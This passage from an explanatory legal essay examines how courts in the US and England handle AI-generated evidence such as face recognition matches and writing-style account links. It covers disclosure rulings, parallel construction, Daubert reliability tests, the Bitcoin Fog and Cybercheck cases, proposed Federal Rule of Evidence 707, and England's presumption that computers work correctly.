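The software's settings also matter. Michael King, a biometrics expert who filed a brief in the Miles case, explained that police may set a low threshold so that the software always fills its list of candidates. An analyst linking accounts could likewise lower the cut-off until a link appeared, and anyone who saw only the top result would not know. A false lead can also spoil later evidence, as when police build a lineup around an innocent lookalike.

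### The man called Midnight

In 2015 two undercover officers in Jacksonville, Florida, bought $50 worth of crack from a man who called himself Midnight, and one of them photographed him with a phone. According to the Florida District Court of Appeals' *Lynch v. State* (2018), a crime analyst searched for people with that nickname, found nobody who resembled him, and then used face recognition software. The software listed Willie Lynch first, with a single star, but the analyst didn't know how many stars were possible. She sent the officers Lynch's photograph and criminal record, and they recognised him as Midnight.

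Lynch's only defence was that police had the wrong man, so he asked for the other photographs on the list. The trial judge thought them irrelevant. The jury convicted Lynch, and he was sentenced to eight years in prison. The appeal court found no breach of *Brady*. It reasoned that Lynch could not show the other people resembled him, that his lawyer had chosen not to call the analyst, and that the jurors had compared the officers' photograph with Lynch himself.

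The officers had met the seller face to face, so Lynch might well have lost even if he had been given the whole list. But the court's first reason is circular, because Lynch could not show what the photographs looked like when the state had not given them to him. Florida's Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2019, so the ruling stands.

In *People v Knight* (Supreme Court, Kings County, 2020), a Brooklyn trial judge also refused a defendant the full list, on facts that better supported the refusal. The software had returned 243 images of possible burglars. The detective looked at only the first 13, and prosecutors gave all of those to the defence. Six of the top seven showed Casey Knight, whom police had identified and arrested without the software. The judge compared the other 230 images to unseen pages of a mug book and found that police had no duty to keep them.

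### Arteaga and Miles

New Jersey's courts have ruled the other way. In November 2019 a man pistol-whipped an employee of a shop in West New York, New Jersey, and stole $8,950. A New Jersey intelligence centre searched for his face, found no match, and offered to try again with a better image. Detectives instead sent their footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective identified Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two employees then picked him from photo lineups. Arteaga, who was from Queens, said he had never been to New Jersey, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024).

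Arteaga's lawyer asked for 13 items, including the software's name and version, its source code and error rates, every edited copy of the suspect's picture, and the analyst's notes and training. Prosecutors handed over the matched photograph with its score and the top ten candidates for each image. The trial judge refused to order the other 11 items because the police had arrested Arteaga based on the witnesses' choices. Three judges of the New Jersey Appellate Division (*State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga*, 2023) ordered prosecutors to produce them.

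The judges wrote that a lineup built around a mistaken match "would leave the witness with no actual perpetrator to choose". They also addressed the circular reasoning on which Lynch had lost. Prosecutors had called the material only "potentially exculpatory", and the judges replied that nobody could know whether it helped Arteaga until somebody produced it. But they did not throw out the two identifications, so a jury could still have heard them.

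Part of the disagreement with Florida comes from timing and the choice of rule. Lynch appealed after his conviction, and under *Brady* he had to show that the photographs would probably have changed the verdict. Arteaga appealed before trial in a state where relevance is enough to require disclosure.

The New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed the ruling on 24 June 2026. Police investigating a 2021 shooting in Jersey City had taken a picture from the Instagram profile of a man known as Fat Daddy and run it through face recognition software. An officer's report recorded a "positive match" for Tybear Miles. The records showed two searches. In one, the top five results were all pictures of Miles, while in the other he ranked eighth out of ten. No witness had identified him as the gunman.

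Justice Douglas Fasciale, writing for a unanimous court, held that prosecutors must disclose which tools police used and how they used them. He thought a fair trial would require at least this basic information in most cases, but he rejected Arteaga's 13 items as a checklist for every defendant. The list that ranked seven other faces above Miles's was relevant to whether somebody else was guilty, and an account link that ranked another seller above BlueHarbour would be relevant for the same reason.

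The ruling covers face recognition in one state. In November, New Jersey legislators were still working out what further safeguards police use of AI needs, according to *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (Janoski, 2026).

### A federal case about software online

Federal prosecutors would probably bring any case against NorthPier, and the closest federal ruling, *United States v. Gonzales* (2019), is less helpful to the defence. It concerns a system for catching people who share child abuse images over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Judge David Campbell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona explained that one program searched the network for internet addresses linked to suspect files and put them in a database as leads. A second program took an address from the database, contacted the computer there and downloaded files from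 it.

The distribution charges against Anthony Gonzales rested on files that the second program recorded downloading from his computer but that the FBI did not find there. Campbell let a defence expert test whether that program could reach files a user had deleted or never shared. He refused tests of the first program, reasoning that even if it had picked out Gonzales because of lawful files, that would be no defence to charges based on what his computer later sent the second program.

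A judge could treat an account link the same way if agents had bought pills from NorthPier and found its private key on the laptop. Those facts would show who ran the account even if the software's match were no better than a guess. The reasoning doesn't work if the laptop holds only BlueHarbour's password and the prosecutor calls an agent to tell the jury that the two refund paragraphs look alike. The case would then still depend on the link, presented as the agent's own observation.

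New Jersey's appeal judges faced that problem in *State v. Ghigliotty* (2020), which they described in the Arteaga ruling. A ballistics expert said he had reached his conclusion with an ordinary microscope, but he had been unable to reach one until he used a new imaging system. The judges required a hearing on whether the system was reliable because it had influenced his opinion.

### Parallel construction

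Disclosure rules are little use to a defendant who never hears about the search. Police sometimes rebuild a case from other sources to hide the first one, a practice known as parallel construction. Reuters described it in 2013 after obtaining documents about the Special Operations Division, a DEA unit that passed on tips from wiretaps, informants, foreign intelligence and a telephone database. According to the documents, agents were to leave the unit out of reports, affidavits and testimony, and to recreate the investigative trail by normal methods. One former federal agent said the unit would tell agents to look for a certain vehicle at a certain truck stop. State police would then find an excuse to stop it and bring a drug dog, and the records would show the case starting with the traffic stop. DEA officials told Reuters that the practice was legal and that agents used it almost daily.

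Police forces also hid their use of cell-site simulators under secrecy agreements with the FBI. These devices imitate a phone mast to find a phone. In Tallahassee, Florida, a judge ordered police to show the device to lawyers for Tadrae McKenzie, who faced at least four years in prison for robbery. Prosecutors offered him a plea deal instead, and he got six months' probation.

Willie Lynch's case also involved some concealment. Pretrial documents did not mention face recognition, and his lawyer learned of it eight days before the trial, according to the ABA Journal. The Florida Times-Union (2018) reported that the arrest report had referred to a mugshot system. Milwaukee police stopped using face recognition in February 2026, but prosecutors are still pursuing cases that involved it. *Despite MPD ban, facial recognition technology is still present* (Blake, 2026) found that it remained unclear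 whether defendants had always learned of its use.

The makers of account-linking software want police to rebuild a case from independent evidence. The abuse is hiding how the case began. If it began with a doubtful wiretap, hiding that keeps a judge from asking whether the wiretap was legal. Reading public advertisements is lawful, so an agent who concealed an account link would mostly be concealing how weak it was. No documented example involves an account link, but Lynch's example shows how easily an agent could hide one. The agent could truthfully write that "analysis of market listings" led to BlueHarbour, without mentioning the software.

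### Software companies and their secrets

Even when prosecutors admit that police used a tool, its maker may refuse to reveal how it works. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), New Jersey's Appellate Division set out a procedure for deciding whether a defendant can see the source code of a DNA program. The party seeking secrecy must first show good cause for it. The defendant must then show a "particularized need" for the information, and the judge considers whether an expert supports the request, how specific it is, and whether a protective order could safeguard the company's property. Pickett won access to the code. In 2015, a California appeal court had denied another defendant access to the same program's code.

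Reading the code can reveal faults. In 2016 a federal judge in New York ordered the city's medical examiner to show a defence expert the code of its own DNA program. The expert found that the program dropped some data from its calculations without notifying the user.

Fasciale, who had written the Pickett ruling before joining the state's highest court, applied the same test in Miles. The trial judge had ordered prosecutors to produce the source code without asking whether Miles needed it. Miles's lawyer told the justices, "I don't know how helpful it will be in my case." The Supreme Court reversed that part of the ruling because the judge had not considered need, but it left Miles free to ask for the code again.

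A lawyer would be right to doubt that account-linking software must be kept secret. Saxena and colleagues have published how VendorLink works, and its scores depend mainly on the advertisements it was trained on. An expert would learn more by running the police's version on accounts whose owners are known than by reading the code. Campbell's order in Arizona allowed something similar, letting the expert examine the download program at a police facility for as long as she reasonably needed, provided she didn't copy it or disclose anything proprietary. A company can agree to those terms without giving up its code.

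The duty to disclose may not cover records held by a private company. The Arteaga judges treated the New York police as part of the prosecution's team, but they cited a drink-driving case in which the duty did not reach documents held by the company that serviced breath-testing machines. If police subscribe to a tool and the company keeps the search logs, a prosecutor could truthfully say that the state doesn't have them.

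### Teaching sellers to hide

The best argument for secrecy is that disclosure helps other sellers avoid detection. Sellers or their lawyers read court papers. If an expert testifies that a misspelling and a refund paragraph gave NorthPier away, other sellers will change their own wording, and police will lose links that might have led to them. Zhang and Zhang's paraphrasing test showed that such changes take little effort.

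Campbell accepted an argument of this kind in the Gonzales case. The database of leads covered thousands of live investigations around the world, and disclosure would have shown offenders which files police were watching. He relied on *Roviaro v. United States* (1957), in which the Supreme Court weighed the government's interest in protecting an informant's identity against the defendant's need to know it. Campbell found that the need for secrecy was greater in Gonzales's case.

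The argument for secrecy is strong for a database of current targets but much weaker for a description of the method, which anyone can find in the research papers. The ranked list falls in between. GreyGull may be under investigation, or may be a seller of something legal who would not want to appear in a drug trial. Judges can protect such people with an order that restricts the list to the defence lawyer and an expert, or by reading it in private first. The Arteaga ruling allowed for both. But then the man from Ohio, who may know exactly who GreyGull is, could not look at the list himself.

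Prosecutors have already conceded much of this. New Jersey's attorney general told the justices in Miles that it was prudent to disclose which image police had searched, what matches they found and the general context. Those disclosures would have given Lynch what he asked for.

### The record an account link should leave

A disclosure order achieves little if nobody kept the records. Under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police who lose evidence that was only potentially useful do not violate due process unless they acted in bad faith. In *Miles*, the New Jersey State Police could find no record of a request related to the case, and the public defender's office said it was "very unclear" where the search results had come from.

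An unrecorded search that found no match can matter as much as a lost record of one that did. On 30 November 2026, Robert Dillon's lawyers asked the court to accept an amended complaint alleging that a second employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the suspect's picture through several face recognition programs three days after the 93 percent match and found nothing. According to Torpey (2026), in *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested*, they say nobody told the Jacksonville Beach police. They also now name a patrol officer, not the sergeant who forwarded the result, as the person who ran the first search. The city opposes the amendment, and the judge had not ruled on it by 2 December.

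In England, the code of practice under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 already requires investigators to record and keep relevant material, including negative information.

Keeping the record of an account link would cost little. In the Gonzales case, federal prosecutors estimated that copying the relevant part of the database for the defence would take more than 300 hours and cost up to $100,000, but a search of advertisements leaves mostly text. For an expert to test the link between NorthPier and BlueHarbour two years later, the police unit would need to have saved:

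- the name and exact version of the model, with a stored copy or a contract that obliges the company to keep one, because a retrained model may give a different score
- the texts that the software compared, word for word, with the date and market of each and any changes the unit made before the search
- the number of accounts in the search and how the unit chose them
- the full ranked list with its scores, including GreyGull
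- the threshold, who set it, and whether they did so before or after seeing the results
- every other search the unit ran on NorthPier, with any tool, including those that found nothing
- the analyst's notes, with the analyst's name and training, the reasons for preferring BlueHarbour to GreyGull, and what the analyst already knew about the man from Ohio when making that choice.

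## What courts require before a link can be shown to a jury

Records like these would let an expert for the man from Ohio repeat the search, but they would also help the prosecutor. If the laptop held only BlueHarbour's password, nothing except the resemblance between the accounts ties the man to NorthPier's sales, and the prosecutor will want the jury to hear about that resemblance. The judge must first decide whether to allow it, usually at a hearing without the jury.

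In US federal courts, whether a link can be shown to a jury depends on Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert witnesses. The side calling an expert must show that the witness is qualified and that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Since December 2023 the rule has stated that the judge must find each point more likely than not. Before then, many judges left doubts about reliability for the jury to weigh, according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Furman, a federal trial judge in New York, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the rules.

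Judges take most of their tests for reliability from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The lower courts had rejected the plaintiffs' experts because other scientists did not generally accept their methods. The Supreme Court made general acceptance one of several considerations. A judge should also ask whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, and whether standards control its use. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended this duty to experts of every kind and stressed that the list is flexible. New York and several other states still ask mainly about general acceptance.

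### An account-linking model under the Daubert factors

Suppose the prosecutor's expert wants to say that NorthPier and BlueHarbour probably have the same owner because a model gave the pair a score of 0.80.

Models that link online accounts can be tested, and researchers have tested them against telephone numbers and account names. Those tests don't check the expert's claim that one person runs both accounts. *Daubert* requires the method to fit the question in the case. Police could test the expert's claim more directly by running the model on accounts from solved cases.

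Peer review helps the prosecutor less than it seems to. VendorLink and IDTraffickers both passed review for computational linguistics conferences, where reviewers mainly judge whether a method improves on earlier ones. The defence would also point the judge to the researchers' advice not to treat their findings as direct evidence. If the police used a commercial tool instead, there may be no paper to review.

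No one has published the error rate the judge needs. A prosecutor might offer IDTraffickers' score of 0.885, but that is not a false-link rate. The Supreme Court's phrase "known or potential" error rate allows a careful estimate, but nobody has produced one for drug advertisements.

DNA laboratories and the police sites that use the ballistics network follow written standards. Analysts who link accounts have no such standards, so they can choose the cut-off, the accounts to search and how much of each account's text to include. One unit might count a score of 0.80 as a link while another requires 0.90.

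Whether a method is generally accepted depends on which experts the judge counts. Computational linguists broadly accept that software can tell authors apart in controlled tests, and forensic linguists accept some comparisons of writing when the test reproduces the conditions of the case. Probably few people in either group accept a raw similarity score as proof that two accounts have one owner.

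A judge who took these factors seriously would probably exclude the opinion. Not every judge would, because the list is flexible. Critics have long complained that courts are lenient with prosecutors' forensic experts.

An expert must also apply the method reliably. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) collected two examples of failures for its May meeting. In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, a patent case, a federal court in Delaware rejected an expert's use of a commercial program that scored the importance of patents because he could not explain how it calculated the scores. A detective who reports BlueHarbour's 0.80 without knowing how it was calculated would have the same problem. In *Matter of Weber*, a dispute over a trust, a New York judge gave Microsoft's Copilot chatbot the same request more than once and got a different figure each time. VendorLink should give the same score each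 time an expert runs the same version on the same texts. A tool that uses a language model to compare two people's posts may not, so its user would have to show how much the answer varies.

### Similarities, but no author

The closest US precedent on writing style is *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a prosecution over anonymous threats in New Jersey. The government called James Fitzgerald, an FBI agent who had also worked on the comparison of the Unabomber's writings. He had compared the threats with texts Roy Van Wyk was known to have written, and proposed to tell the jury that Van Wyk had written the threats.

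Judge William Bassler let Fitzgerald point out the similarities and say how often he had seen a particular quirk, but did not let him name the author. Bassler found that this kind of analysis had no known error rate, no recognised standard and no system for accrediting experts. He followed other judges who had set the same limit on testimony by handwriting examiners. A federal appeal court affirmed the judgment in 2001 without a published opinion, so *Van Wyk* remains a trial judge's ruling, which other judges may follow or ignore.

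Under the compromise, jurors can check for themselves that two texts share a misspelling, and an expert who has read thousands of letters may point out things they would miss. But jurors must then decide what the similarities prove, which is the hardest step and the one they are least able to take. The significance of a shared misspelling depends on how many other people make it, and Fitzgerald could judge that only from his own experience. A jury that hears a list of similarities from an FBI agent will probably guess what he thinks they prove.

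The problem would be worse for NorthPier. Fitzgerald compared the threats with the writing of a man who was already a suspect, so the similarities were new information. An expert who listed BlueHarbour's similarities to NorthPier would be repeating the software's work. A judge who followed *Van Wyk* would need to let the defence tell the jury how the police found the pair and show jurors GreyGull's advertisements.

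A prosecutor may not need an expert. Under Rule 901, jurors can compare a disputed text with a genuine one, and courts often accept an e-mail's contents and style as some evidence of who sent it. The prosecutor could show jurors the two refund paragraphs without mentioning the software, and there would be no Daubert hearing unless the defence knew enough to ask for one.

### Bitcoin Fog

The judge in Roman Sterlingov's trial went further than the court in *Van Wyk* by admitting a link produced by software whose makers had not measured its error rate. Police arrested Sterlingov, a Swedish national, at Los Angeles airport in April 2021 for running Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed customers' coins to hide where they came from. According to L33tz and Baydakova, the government said Bitcoin Fog had handled close to $336 million in bitcoin, including $78 million connected with darknet markets such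 as Silk Road and AlphaBay.

Prosecutors relied on Reactor, a proprietary program that Chainalysis sells, to show which addresses belonged to Bitcoin Fog. Reactor groups addresses that fund the same payment, and it uses other spending patterns and information from outside the blockchain. The defence argued that Chainalysis had no scientific figure for how often these groups were wrong. A Chainalysis witness agreed at a pretrial hearing that she knew of none.

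Money Laundering Watch reports that Judge Randolph Moss admitted the evidence under the amended Rule 702 on 29 February 2024, shortly before the trial. The missing error rate counted against the software, but Moss gave more weight to other signs that it was reliable, including investigators' experience of comparing its groups with records obtained elsewhere. The defence could still challenge the software in front of the jury. Jurors convicted Sterlingov of conspiracy to launder money and of breaking federal and local money-transmission laws, and he was sentenced to twelve and a half years.

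Sterlingov has appealed, arguing that prosecutors failed to tie him to a crime in Washington, where they tried him, and that the forensic evidence against him was circumstantial (Keely, 2025, *Bitcoin Fog Operator Fights Conviction Over Venue, Evidence*). The federal appeal court in Washington heard the case on 12 May 2026, and the judges seemed unsure how to rule, according to Dreid (2026, *DC Circ. Asks Why Gov't Used 'Toxic' Detail In Crypto Trial*). The court seems not to have ruled by early December. If it overturns the conviction because of where the trial took place, it may never rule on clustering.

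Until then, *Sterlingov* is the best precedent for a prosecutor who has a link but no error rate. Another judge of the same court let clustering support a search warrant, but that opinion is a weaker guide because a federal appeal court has never required warrant applications to meet the *Daubert* standard, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *When blockchain analytics meet the Daubert test*.

The precedent would help less with NorthPier, because nobody has checked writing-style links against outside records as investigators had checked Reactor's groups. A false link would also defeat the case for NorthPier's sales, which rests on that link alone. By contrast, if Reactor wrongly added some addresses to Bitcoin Fog, the government's total would be too high, but the service would still have laundered money.

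### Cybercheck

Prosecutors offered results from Cybercheck in murder cases, although nobody outside the company that sold it could check the tool. The Canadian company, Global Intelligence, sold it to US police as a way to find evidence in people's online traces, including evidence that somebody had been near a crime scene. The company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified as the expert.

In April 2024, lawyers for two men accused of murder in a fatal robbery in Akron, Ohio, asked the court to make Mosher hand over the program's code and algorithm. They also alleged that he had lied under oath about his expertise and about when and where the technology had been used, according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The company declined to comment, citing the court proceedings. In another Akron murder case, a judge had reportedly barred the evidence after Mosher refused to explain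 the method.

WIRED reported a similar case in Colorado. When prosecutors in Boulder County planned to use Cybercheck in a case about child abuse images, the defence lawyer Eric Zale hired private investigators to look into Mosher's background. Mosher had told the court he had testified as an expert in two Canadian cases, the kind of claim the Akron lawyers disputed. Prosecutors dropped the charges after the questions began, so the court never ruled on whether the software worked.

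New York State Police cited Cybercheck in 2023 when they charged Edward Holley with killing Megan McDonald twenty years earlier. Gomez (2024), in *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police*, reported that the evidence might never be usable in court. Messages Gomez obtained show that an investigator and Mosher knew the county's prosecutors had concerns about it.

These challenges depended on defence lawyers who had the time, or the money for investigators, to check an expert's confident claims about himself. A judge at a *Daubert* hearing mostly sees what the two sides bring, so if the defence brings nothing, a tool with a published paper can look much the same as one with an invented history. A company that sells account links made with a secret method would pose the same danger.

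### Whom the defence can cross-examine

The Sixth Amendment gives defendants in US criminal cases the right to confront the witnesses against them. Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors generally cannot use a statement made as a substitute for testimony unless the person who made it testifies, or is unavailable and the defence had an earlier chance to question them. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a laboratory's certificate that a substance was cocaine.

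On the usual view, the rule does not cover software because software is not a person. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court considered a satellite image on which Google Earth had marked a set of coordinates. The court held that when the program places such a marker itself, nobody has made a statement, so there is nobody to confront. By that reasoning, the man from Ohio could not object to the score of 0.80 on the ground that he had no chance to question its source.

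He could still ask to question the people whose work the score relies on. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the analyst who tested suspected drugs for the state's laboratory had stopped working there before Jason Smith's trial. Prosecutors instead called an analyst who had done none of the tests. He read the first analyst's notes and gave what he called his own opinion, which agreed with hers.

Arizona argued that the notes only explained the basis for the new witness's opinion. The Supreme Court disagreed because the notes supported his opinion only if they were true. When an expert repeats an absent analyst's statements for that kind of support, the prosecution is using them as evidence. The Court sent the case back for the Arizona courts to decide whether the absent analyst had written the notes as testimony. Furman reports that lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely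 on such notes without revealing them to the jury, though most seem to think not.

If the analyst who chose BlueHarbour over GreyGull has since left the police, a colleague who presents that choice from the analyst's notes is in much the same position as the second expert in *Smith*. The colleague could avoid the problem by loading the saved texts and model version, rerunning the search and making an independent choice. The record that the defence wants for checking the link therefore also protects the prosecutor if a witness leaves.

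A court would be unlikely to treat the training labels as testimony, because Saxena and colleagues sorted the Backpage advertisements for research, years before anyone might use the result against a particular defendant. The answer might change if a police unit trained its own model on a list of sellers and aliases that detectives had compiled for use in prosecutions. The detectives would then have made claims about who ran which account, and the model's output would be only as reliable as those claims. No court seems to have decided this question.

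A cooperative developer could explain how the model learned and how it performed in tests, but not why these two accounts scored 0.80. An expert can break down a LambdaG score word by word, which would give the lawyer more to ask about.

### Proposed Rule 707

These requirements apply when the prosecutor calls an expert, but US evidence law has a gap when the witness is not one. No rule squarely stops a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, according to Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Rule 702 covers experts, and the officer would not claim to be one.

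A recent case found by the advisory committee's staff shows how low the remaining hurdle is. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman whose mail had gone missing put an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an envelope addressed to herself and traced it to the defendant's home. She could not say how the device worked, but she had tried it once in a parcel to her brother. A federal appeal court held that this was enough under Rule 901, which requires only some evidence that a process gives accurate results. The AirTag's location was probably correct, and most people would accept the outcome, but an officer could introduce an account link in the same way, after one successful trial run.

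The committee responded by proposing Rule 707. As published in August 2025, it would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. Of the 59 comments Furman counted by the deadline of 16 February 2026, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

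The most common complaint was about the word "machine". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, a computer printout is machine-generated evidence. The draft excluded the output of "simple scientific instruments", but critics thought nobody would know what those were. Others argued that the rule addressed a problem that did not exist. One witness in January quoted a commentary to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which predicted that parties would rarely take the risk of offering AI output without an expert. The Justice Department told the committee it would prefer no rule because judges could already require an expert when they thought one was necessary. The American Bar Association also opposed the rule as redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*.

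Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, replied to the committee in May that such evidence was already appearing in her colleagues' cases. She distinguished a program that copies the contents of a phone, which may need no expert, from one that uses those contents to infer who is connected to whom. Account linking is plainly the second kind. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who has advised on the rule, said that under the present rules a judge could admit such an inference through an ordinary witness without testing its reliability.

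Some commenters objected instead that the rule would do too little, because once a judge found the software reliable, a party might show its output to jurors with no expert for the other side to question. They wanted to require an expert every time. The committee's staff were reluctant, because unbiased tests might one day prove a tool reliable without a witness to vouch for it.

In May the committee chose a compromise draft that covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machines, drops the exception for simple instruments and requires reasonable notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof. The draft defines AI to include systems that make predictions or recommendations, which would cover a system that produces a ranked list of accounts.

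An explanatory note to the draft rule contains the most useful checklist so far for assessing a link. Judges should consider whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, and whether its records would allow somebody to reproduce the result. If nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, the judge should usually exclude that answer unless validation studies show a low error rate. VendorLink would fail on today's evidence because it has no ground truth and no false-link rate, though the draft rule would not affect its use as a lead.

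The committee put the rule on the agenda of a mini-conference with technologists and trial lawyers instead of sending the new draft out for comment. LexVisio dates the conference to 15 October 2026. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, Lawyers for Civil Justice urged the organisers to ask whether a jury can meaningfully test AI evidence without an expert to cross-examine. The committee does not seem to have published the results of the meeting or another draft by early December. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already reported in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

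Bellin would close the gap by treating an AI system's statements as hearsay. Witnesses generally cannot repeat in court what another person told them, and Bellin would apply the same rule to a program's output, with exceptions for the more trustworthy kinds of statement. Furman's committee doubted that hearsay law was suitable, because its remedy is to question the speaker in court and nobody can cross-examine a program. But courts already admit many kinds of hearsay without questioning the speaker, so that objection is not decisive. Under Bellin's approach, an agent would at least need a hearsay exception to tell the jury that the software linked NorthPier to BlueHarbour.

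### England's presumption about computers

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require proof that the computer was working properly. Computer Weekly reports that Parliament repealed it after the Law Commission, the official law-reform body, recommended the presumption instead.

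The Post Office scandal showed the danger of presuming that computers are reliable. For years the Post Office prosecuted the people who ran its branches over shortfalls recorded by Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. In December 2019 a High Court judgment found that faults in Horizon could have caused such shortfalls. A defendant in principle needs little evidence to displace the presumption, and Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* notes that prosecutors must then prove the system's reliability to the criminal standard. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence of Horizon's faults.

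In January 2025 the government asked for views on changing the rule. Probable Futures, a research project on the use of AI in criminal justice, argued that prosecutors should have to prove that software is reliable, and should treat a technology's errors as evidence that may help the accused. The Ministry of Justice warned that making prosecutors prove that every device works could slow cases, including rape cases that depend on digital evidence. It suggested separating ordinary digital material, such as text messages, from evidence generated by software. NorthPier's advertisements would then count as ordinary digital material, and the link to BlueHarbour as evidence generated by software. The government that asked for views left office in 2026, and the presumption still seems to be in force.

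The presumption would help a prosecutor with an account link less than it helped the Post Office, because it concerns whether the computer worked as designed. VendorLink could work as designed and still give a score of 0.80 to two accounts that belong to different people, so the prosecutor would need an expert to explain what the score means. English judges admit expert opinion only if its scientific basis is sufficiently reliable, and they consider many of the same points as American judges do under *Daubert*.

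Section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 may create another obstacle. If a machine's statement depends for its accuracy on information that a person supplied, the prosecution must prove that the information was accurate. A defence lawyer could argue that a link depends on the labels used to train the model, and that the prosecution must therefore prove that each label identified one seller.
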